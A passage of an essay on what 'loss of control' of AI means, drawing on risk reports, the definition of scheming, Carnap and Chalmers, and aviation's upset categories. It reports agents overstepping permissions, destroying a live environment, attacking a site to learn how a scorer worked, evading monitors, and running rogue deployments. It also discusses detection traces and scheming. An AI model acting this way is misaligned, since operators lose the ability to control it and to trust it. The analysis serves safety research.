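If the chance of a trigger is 1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance reaches 63 per cent after a century and keeps approaching certainty. But if people learned from experience and halved the risk every year, starting from 1 per cent, the chance of a trigger *ever* occurring would be just under 2 per cent. An outcome that is possible every year is therefore not inevitable if the risk falls quickly enough. Stix and colleagues recommend something close to this, which is to hold the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through emergency plans, testing and constant monitoring. The real disagreement is over whether anyone could keep reducing the risk while AI systems became more capable, and a definition can't settle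 that.

### What a "low" risk rating supports

Companies also make risk arguments, and theirs tend to be reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings. It relies on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without being caught. It also claims that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

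SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" and attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. So the company treated events that were far from catastrophic as evidence about catastrophic risk. This was reasonable because the incidents revealed something about how its models behave and how well its precautions work.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review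 was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Low risk can rest on different facts, and these support different claims about control.

| Why catastrophe is unlikely | Kind of control it supports | If models become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| The model couldn't defeat people's efforts to stop it | People can regain control (the Safety Report's sense) | The reason weakens |
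| Safeguards would catch or block it | People can constrain it, even if it resists | It holds only if safeguards improve as fast |
| The model wouldn't try | People can reliably direct it (the EU Code's sense) | It holds only if good behaviour carries over to stronger models |

The review mostly supports the claim in the first row. Quoting METR's agreement as evidence that Anthropic can reliably direct its models would use a finding about one sense of control to support a claim about another. Similarly, parents can carry a struggling three-year-old out of a shop because they are stronger, even if the child does not do as it is told. They will lose this kind of control as the child grows, unless it learns to cooperate.

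Such reassurance also goes out of date. The rating covers models as of July 15, 2026. If stronger models would erode people's advantage in two years at the old rate of progress, they would do so in one year at twice that rate. Anthropic's threshold for concern about automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress, according to SiliconANGLE. The August report states with reduced confidence that the company had not yet met this threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, points out that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to measure further improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had much deeper access to the company's data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July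 models was low but called it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In a similar earlier disagreement, Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results was very low. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by later evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields, so here too safety depended on the limits of the model's capabilities.

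### Evidence that would connect small incidents to large ones

Evidence bears on the severe risk to the extent that it is more likely if the risk is real than if it is not. In symbols, where $H$ is the hypothesis that AI companies are on course for a loss of control in Carlsmith's sense and $E$ is the evidence,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

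Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent probability for $H$. Careless agents will overstep their permissions whether or not $H$ is true, so such incidents might have a probability of 95 per cent if it is true and 80 per cent if it is false. Learning of them raises the estimate only to about 23 per cent. A finding six times as likely if $H$ is true as if it is false would raise the estimate from 20 to 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why another hundred deleted files should change few minds, and why investigators should look for findings that the two hypotheses predict differently.

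All four incidents in Anthropic's search occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and had removed the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. The four incidents therefore provide little more evidence about faulty test environments than one would. The two alignment issues are more worrying, because motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a task could also lead a far more capable model to do something irreversible. Investigators could find out which cause mattered more by repeating the runs with only one of them changed. If the harmful behaviour disappears once the model has accurate information about where it is, the incidents are weaker evidence of the severe risk than if the behaviour persists.

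How the behaviour changes as models become more capable also matters. A single rate for each model isn't enough, because the two parts of Bouke's escape hazard, the inclination to overstep and the chance of success, can move in opposite directions. If the inclination halves from one generation to the next while the chance of success triples, the rate of successful violations rises by half. Newer Claude models have attacked less often in replays of the UK AISI incident, while Mythos 5.2 evaded a monitor far more often than earlier models when asked to try. Evaluators would have to run the same tests on several generations, report both quantities, and try to check whether the models recognised the test. Even a clear trend could mislead, because relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report.

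Failed recovery would be the most direct evidence, because it separates a rogue act from a loss of control in Carlsmith's account, and a deviation from something worse in Stix and colleagues'. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an AI-generated summary, the main finding was that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but not made them highly robust. If that is right, people could still have ended them. A later assessment that found robust deployments would be much stronger evidence of severe risk than any number of new small ones.

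Recovery has already been slow or incomplete in some cases. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same name, repeats the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the summer at OpenAI, in which successive secret "civilizations" of agents arose, were wiped out and started again. Stopping the agents had evidently not removed what produced them. Anthropic found one of its four incidents, from January 2026, only in August, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

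For every incident, companies could record how long an agent acted before anyone noticed, how long people then took to stop it, and whether the behaviour came back. They could also hold drills in which one team sets up a network of agents and another has to find and stop all of it, including scheduled jobs and copies on rented servers. If stopping the agents took an hour with one generation of models, a day with the next and a week with the one after, that would be a reason to fear a severe loss of control even if none of the agents had done any damage.

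## When a precise definition helps and when it adds little

The short argument from small incidents to catastrophe fails because one term has both a weak and a strong sense. Stricter definitions are the obvious remedy. Matthew Barnett, who has worked on forecasting AI progress, recommends them for much of the vocabulary of AI risk, arguing that vague terms distort people's risk estimates. "Aligned AI" can mean a system that shares somebody's values exactly, or one that follows ordinary moral rules, perhaps only to avoid punishment. "Power-seeking" can describe both staging a coup and working an honest job, since a worker also acquires resources to pursue goals. Acquiring resources may be useful for almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that staging a coup would be useful for almost any goal.

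Barnett imagines a traveller from 2030 who reports that AI agents are "schemers" by default. Most listeners would sharply raise their estimate of the chance of human extinction. The traveller then explains that these agents sometimes profess views they don't hold to avoid a penalty, much as people do at work. The listeners lower their estimate again because they now know what the traveller meant by "schemers".

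Some researchers reply that they use such words vaguely on purpose, because their ideas are still vague. They argue that until people understand minds much better, most attempts at precision will formalise the wrong thing and hide where the confusion lies. In chemistry, for example, Antoine Lavoisier held that all acids contain oxygen, and gave the element a name meaning "acid-former". In 1810 Humphry Davy showed that what is now called hydrochloric acid contains none. Chemists could discover Lavoisier's mistake because they still called the substance an acid by an older, looser standard, which was that it tasted sour and turned certain dyes red. If they had strictly applied Lavoisier's criterion, they would have concluded that it was not an acid.

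A definition of loss of control could fail in the same way. If researchers in 2015 had defined it as "the system resists its off switch", the definition would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face only if somebody had tried to stop them and failed.

Another reply to Barnett is that vagueness does no harm unless it leads to an identifiable mistake, so critics of a vague term should point to one. This is a fair demand, and critics of "loss of control" can meet it, because people confuse the term's weak and strong senses. Barnett's own example was a different word, and it is less clear that its vagueness has led to a mistake.

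### "Schemer": a definition that didn't end the argument

Barnett complained that Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming never clearly defined a schemer, but somebody pointed out that it did. The report defines a schemer as an AI that aims for a high reward during training, which it calls "gaming" the training, as a way to gain power for itself or other AIs. The same person added that an employee who fakes loyalty to win a promotion would be a schemer by that standard.

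Barnett then asked what fraction of human beings are schemers, if growing up counts as training. The other person answered that people are not schemers in relation to growing up, because succeeding at it doesn't bring them power. Barnett was not satisfied, because the definition doesn't specify how often a system must behave this way or how much power it must seek. An AI that once flattered its trainers to keep access to a database might qualify. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent, assuming that developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme, but how alarming that figure is depends on which systems count as schemers.

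So the definition identified a motive but left its strength and frequency open. Some researchers defend a sharp line between an AI that lies about its aims 99 per cent of the time and one that always lies, because it affects what a tester can do. If a tester puts the same question to 300 copies of the first AI, and their answers are independent, the chance of at least one honest answer is

$$1-0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

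For the second AI the chance is zero, so this method of detection stops working.

Critics of the line point out that an honest AI might falsely confess, as human suspects sometimes do under leading questions. If it did so 1 per cent of the time, there would be the same 95 per cent probability of at least one confession from 300 copies, and the tester would learn nothing from it. If it falsely confessed only once in 10,000 answers, the probability would be about 3 per cent, and a confession would be strong evidence of scheming. The value of the sharp line therefore depends on the rate of false confessions, which someone has to measure because refining the definition of "schemer" cannot reveal it.

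One researcher tried to define scheming exactly by applying the concept to a pattern of computation inside an AI instead of the whole AI. A pattern's influence is how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change when the pattern is removed. A scheming pattern is one that gains influence by pursuing something that its influence will bring about. This definition avoids calling an AI a schemer because of one stray motive. But the researcher conceded that it is harder to say what a pattern "pursues", so the least understood part of the concept remained imprecise.

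### Names that suggest too much

Turner worries more about the associations of familiar words than about missing definitions. *Danger of suggestive terminology* lists dozens of such words, including "agent", "reward", "learning" and "hallucination". The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 about programs labelled "UNDERSTAND". He advised programmers to use a meaningless label such as G0034 and see whether they could persuade anyone that G0034 understood something. He also joked that researchers on "mechanical translation" might have kept their government funding if they had called it "word-by-word text manipulation".

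"Loss of control" is also a suggestive name. It implies that people had control before, that they lost it at some moment, and perhaps that the AI now has it. Replacing the name with a neutral one shows how much those associations influence readers. If Ying and colleagues had reported "event G0034" in 55 per cent of one set of runs, readers would have to look up the term, and would find that it meant an agent doing something it no longer knew was forbidden.

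Turner goes further and holds that much of the case for accidental catastrophe depends on word games. The disagreement is clearest over an argument Ajeya Cotra made in 2022. Roughly, she argued that an AI trained on reward would eventually do best by seizing control, because it could then secure as much reward as possible. A defender replied that the argument still stands if one replaces "reward" with "whatever the training process reinforced". Turner thinks that without the word "reward", there is less reason to single out this goal from all those that training might produce.

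Both have a point. The argument is still coherent after the substitution, but one premise now clearly needs evidence, namely that training for high scores produces systems that care about scores in new situations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out how a scorer worked are some evidence for it. People can investigate that premise whichever terms they use.

Policing vocabulary also slows discussion. Someone who says "expected reward" usually means a weighted average and does not imagine a machine looking forward to something, so nobody learns anything if that person has to add a disclaimer every time. It is easier to ask for an example and carry it through the argument. If somebody claims that a powerful optimiser would take over the world, the listener can ask for a case and might hear about an AI whose goal is to make as many left shoes as possible. The listener can then raise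 a specific objection, such as that nobody would build a system with that goal.

### Carnap's criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied how scientists replace a loose everyday concept with a better one, a process he called explication. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he gave four criteria for the replacement:

- **Similarity.** It should apply in most of the cases where people used the old concept, although Carnap allowed considerable differences.
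- **Exactness.** Explicit rules should govern its use.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should support many general statements, either scientific laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity.** It should be as simple as the other three criteria permit.

Carnap's example was the word "fish". People once called whales fish because they live in the sea. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales. This departure from everyday usage was worthwhile because zoologists could then say much more about all fish, such as how they breathe.

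Ying and colleagues' definition does well on exactness, simplicity and fruitfulness. They used it to show experimentally that agents overstep much more often when they can't see the rules. It fits ordinary usage less well, because it includes an agent that deletes one advertisement without permission and excludes a benefits agency whose staff can no longer judge its decisions. Carey and Everitt's definition has produced theorems, but it is harder to state and much harder to check. The International AI Safety Report's definition is close to what many people fear, but it is inexact, and few general results depend on it.

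Carnap's criteria can therefore conflict, and they come with no formula for weighing them. "Loss of control" raises a further difficulty, because the similarity criterion assumes that the existing term has a fairly stable usage. A concept close to what an engineer means by the term will be far from what a scholar of existential risk means. Carnap wanted people to clarify the old concept with examples before replacing it, and here the examples suggest there are several old concepts, so anyone who proposes a replacement should say which one it replaces.

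### Dropping the word

In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether people disagree only about a word. They stop using the word and look for a part of their original dispute that they can state without it and still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute was not merely verbal, and if they can't, it probably was.

*Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory* has a stock example about the word "sound". Albert argues that a sound is a pattern of vibrations in the air, because a microphone can record one with nobody present. Barry argues that a sound is an experience, because he can imagine aliens who hear sounds in their heads but have no organ that detects vibrations. Suppose they disagree about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. If they stopped using the word, they would both accept that the air vibrates and that nobody hears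 anything, and they would have nothing left to argue about.

The same test works on the sentence "Nobody has yet lost control of an AI system." Bollinger and colleagues imply something similar when they say they could not check their detection methods against real incidents "because none have been confirmed". They also describe an event at Amazon Web Services in December 2025, when a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug chose to delete and rebuild the live environment as the most efficient solution, causing a 13-hour outage.

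Suppose Ana thinks this event shows the sentence is false, while Ben thinks it is true. Without using the term "loss of control", they might answer as follows.

| Replacement sentence | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a live environment when its task was to fix a bug | True | True |
| The service was working again within a day | True | True |
| An AI system is now running that nobody can stop | False | False |
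| Outages like this one make an unstoppable system more likely | True | False |

If Ana and Ben disagreed only about the original sentence and agreed on all four replacements, their dispute would be verbal, because Ana was using the weak sense and Ben the strong one. But they also disagree about the fourth replacement, and may have been arguing about it all along, though the original sentence was a poor way to raise the question. They can now discuss what would count as evidence, such as whether people take longer to stop each new generation of agents.

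The test has limits because, as Chalmers allows, some concepts may be so basic that people who disagree about them cannot state their disagreement in simpler words. "Ought" is a candidate. Disputes about control can usually be restated as questions about whether anyone could stop a system, change it or undo what it did. But a definition that refers to a "desired" outcome can introduce a dispute over what people ought to want.

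A verbal dispute can also have practical consequences. If Amazon had an insurance policy that paid out for "loss of control of an AI system", who paid for the outage might depend on how Ana and Ben's disagreement was settled, even if they agreed on every fact about the outage. Such a policy should use a more specific term.

### How aviation did it

Airlines and regulators had a similar problem with "loss of control in flight", an official category of aviation accident. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group from industry and government, set up a team that wrote a common list of accident categories so that investigators in different countries would classify accidents the same way.

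Aviation's definition of loss of control is loose, covering a loss of control of the aircraft in flight or a deviation from its intended path. Most of the precision comes from notes on how to apply it. A stall counts as loss of control, but if a crew flies a working aircraft into a mountain they haven't seen, the accident belongs to a different category, controlled flight into terrain. If ice on the wings leads to a loss of control, the investigator records both icing and loss of control. These notes settle borderline cases one at a time, without a theory of what control is.

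Pilots needed something they could read off their instruments. In 1998 a group of aircraft makers, airlines and others published a training guide with numerical limits for an "upset", in which an aircraft unintentionally does any of the following:

- points more than 25 degrees above the horizon
- points more than 10 degrees below it
- banks more than 45 degrees
- stays within these limits but flies at a speed inappropriate for the conditions

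In 2004 James Wilborn of Boeing and John Foster of NASA proposed a numerical test for loss of control in aircraft. They defined five envelopes, each a region on a graph of quantities such as airspeed, angle and structural load, and counted an event as loss of control if the aircraft left at least three of them.

A shared category let analysts count accidents across airlines and countries, and they found that loss of control in flight was for years the leading cause of death on commercial jets. Numerical limits also let airlines search their flight recordings for upsets that had harmed nobody. In 2009 an airliner stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress then required better training, and since 2019 U.S. airlines have had to train pilots to prevent and recover from stalls and upsets. Trainers could design the exercises because they knew which states pilots had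 to recover from.

The numerical limits still did not cover every case. In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. Its flight recorder showed that in the last moments the nose was about 16 degrees up and the wings were banked about 5 degrees. Both angles were well inside the limits, but the aircraft had stalled and was falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute. Only the last item on the list, which contains no number, covers that moment. A pilot who waits for a 45-degree bank before acting has also waited too long. A 2017 revision of the guide describes an upset without the figures and stresses early correction.

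### Why AI has no agreed flight envelope

A 60-degree bank is abnormal for any airliner, whatever its owner or destination. But the limits on an AI agent come mostly from people's permissions. An operator may want a thousand files deleted when the same deletion would be a disaster for someone else, and the permissions change with every task.

Aviation also has a few physical quantities that every aircraft's instruments record in the same units, whereas the agent evaluations that Bouke audited use 17 different units for a single attempt. Engineers know where the boundary of a stall lies because test pilots can approach one at a safe height and recover, but nobody can responsibly do the same with a permanent loss of control. Unlike an aircraft, an AI system may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

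Bollinger and colleagues identified 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave, and rated how useful each would be for detecting such a system. One of the highest rated was network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of them whenever it reasons. They gave a low rating to activity at an inhuman pace, such as posting within a thousandth of a second, because it is easy to mimic. But a system that runs entirely on its owner's computers leaves outsiders far less to see, and none of these traces has an agreed normal range.

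Engineers can still define an envelope, or set of limits, for one system at a time. Barrett and colleagues adapt a safety-engineering method that starts with the losses people want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Engineers then model who or what controls each part of the system and look for commands that could cause those states. Barrett and colleagues apply the method to an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The resulting limits are specific to that agency, and another organisation would have to set its own. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the method could apply to AGI or superintelligence. For now, the closest AI could come to aviation's achievement is probably a shared list of categories with notes on borderline cases, which aviation produced without needing a universal envelope.

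### What precision costs

People can evade a precise threshold by staying just below it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split their deposits into smaller ones to avoid the report, and Congress made that a crime. A developer that wants to stay outside California's law on frontier models could similarly stop training just short of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ying and colleagues' definition can be evaded more simply, because an operator that dropped all restrictions and authorised every action would record no unauthorised effects, and its rate of loss of control would fall to zero.

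A precise definition also excludes events that narrowly fail to meet it. Any cutoff does this, but people tend to forget that somebody chose it. For example, an official who sees only Stix and colleagues' labels could conclude that an event just below their dollar threshold needs no response, though the same fault might as easily have caused a loss just above it.

The third drawback is false agreement, which a formula can produce if people interpret its terms differently. False agreement usually comes from vague words, as Helen Toner argues in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*. Three people discussing AGI can believe they mean the same thing when one means a current model with tools, another a system that could run civilisation without humans, and the third a machine that works exactly like a human brain.

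Suppose two companies use Ying and colleagues' formula on agents that behave identically. In 1,000 runs, the agents do something expressly forbidden in 20, and something neither forbidden nor requested in another 150. The first company authorises whatever it hasn't forbidden, and reports a loss-of-control rate of 2 per cent. The second authorises only what it has requested, and reports 17 per cent. A customer who saw the same formula in both reports would probably choose the first company, whereas one who saw a vague definition might have asked what the numbers meant.

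### When to ask for a definition

A more precise definition of loss of control helps when classifying a case differently would change what someone does. Sometimes the classification determines a legal duty. For example, a company that has 15 days to report a loss of control incident needs to know whether an event counts as one, and therefore whether the 15 days have begun. The definition doesn't need to cover everything people fear about AI, but two lawyers should be able to apply it in the same way, and it should include notes on the most likely borderline cases.

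Evaluators also need a fixed definition to tell whether agents are getting better or worse. They have to count the same events each year and publish what they treated as authorised. A slightly arbitrary definition that stays the same is often more useful for this than a better one that changes annually. If evaluators change the definition, they can rescore the old records under the new one.

A precise definition helps when a proof depends on its exact wording. Carey and Everitt's guarantee is weaker for a system that "nearly always" shuts down than for one that always does, so anyone who relies on it has to know which of the two the theorem assumes.

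A precise definition adds little if people already agree on the facts and on what to do. Engineers who find an agent copying itself to an outside server will stop it and fix the weakness that allowed it, whether they call the event loss of control, a security breach or a bug. They may need the right label later for a report, but they shouldn't wait for it before acting.

A definition can also do harm when people don't yet understand what they are defining, as is probably the case with gradual disempowerment. Researchers can name factors that might matter, such as whether staff can still do a job without AI or whether voters can still change a policy, but nobody knows how these combine. Tracking several factors separately, along with cases that seem to fit none of them, would teach researchers more than setting an official threshold. If a law needs a threshold, its drafters can give the threshold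 its own narrow name and a review date, so that nobody mistakes it for the whole problem.
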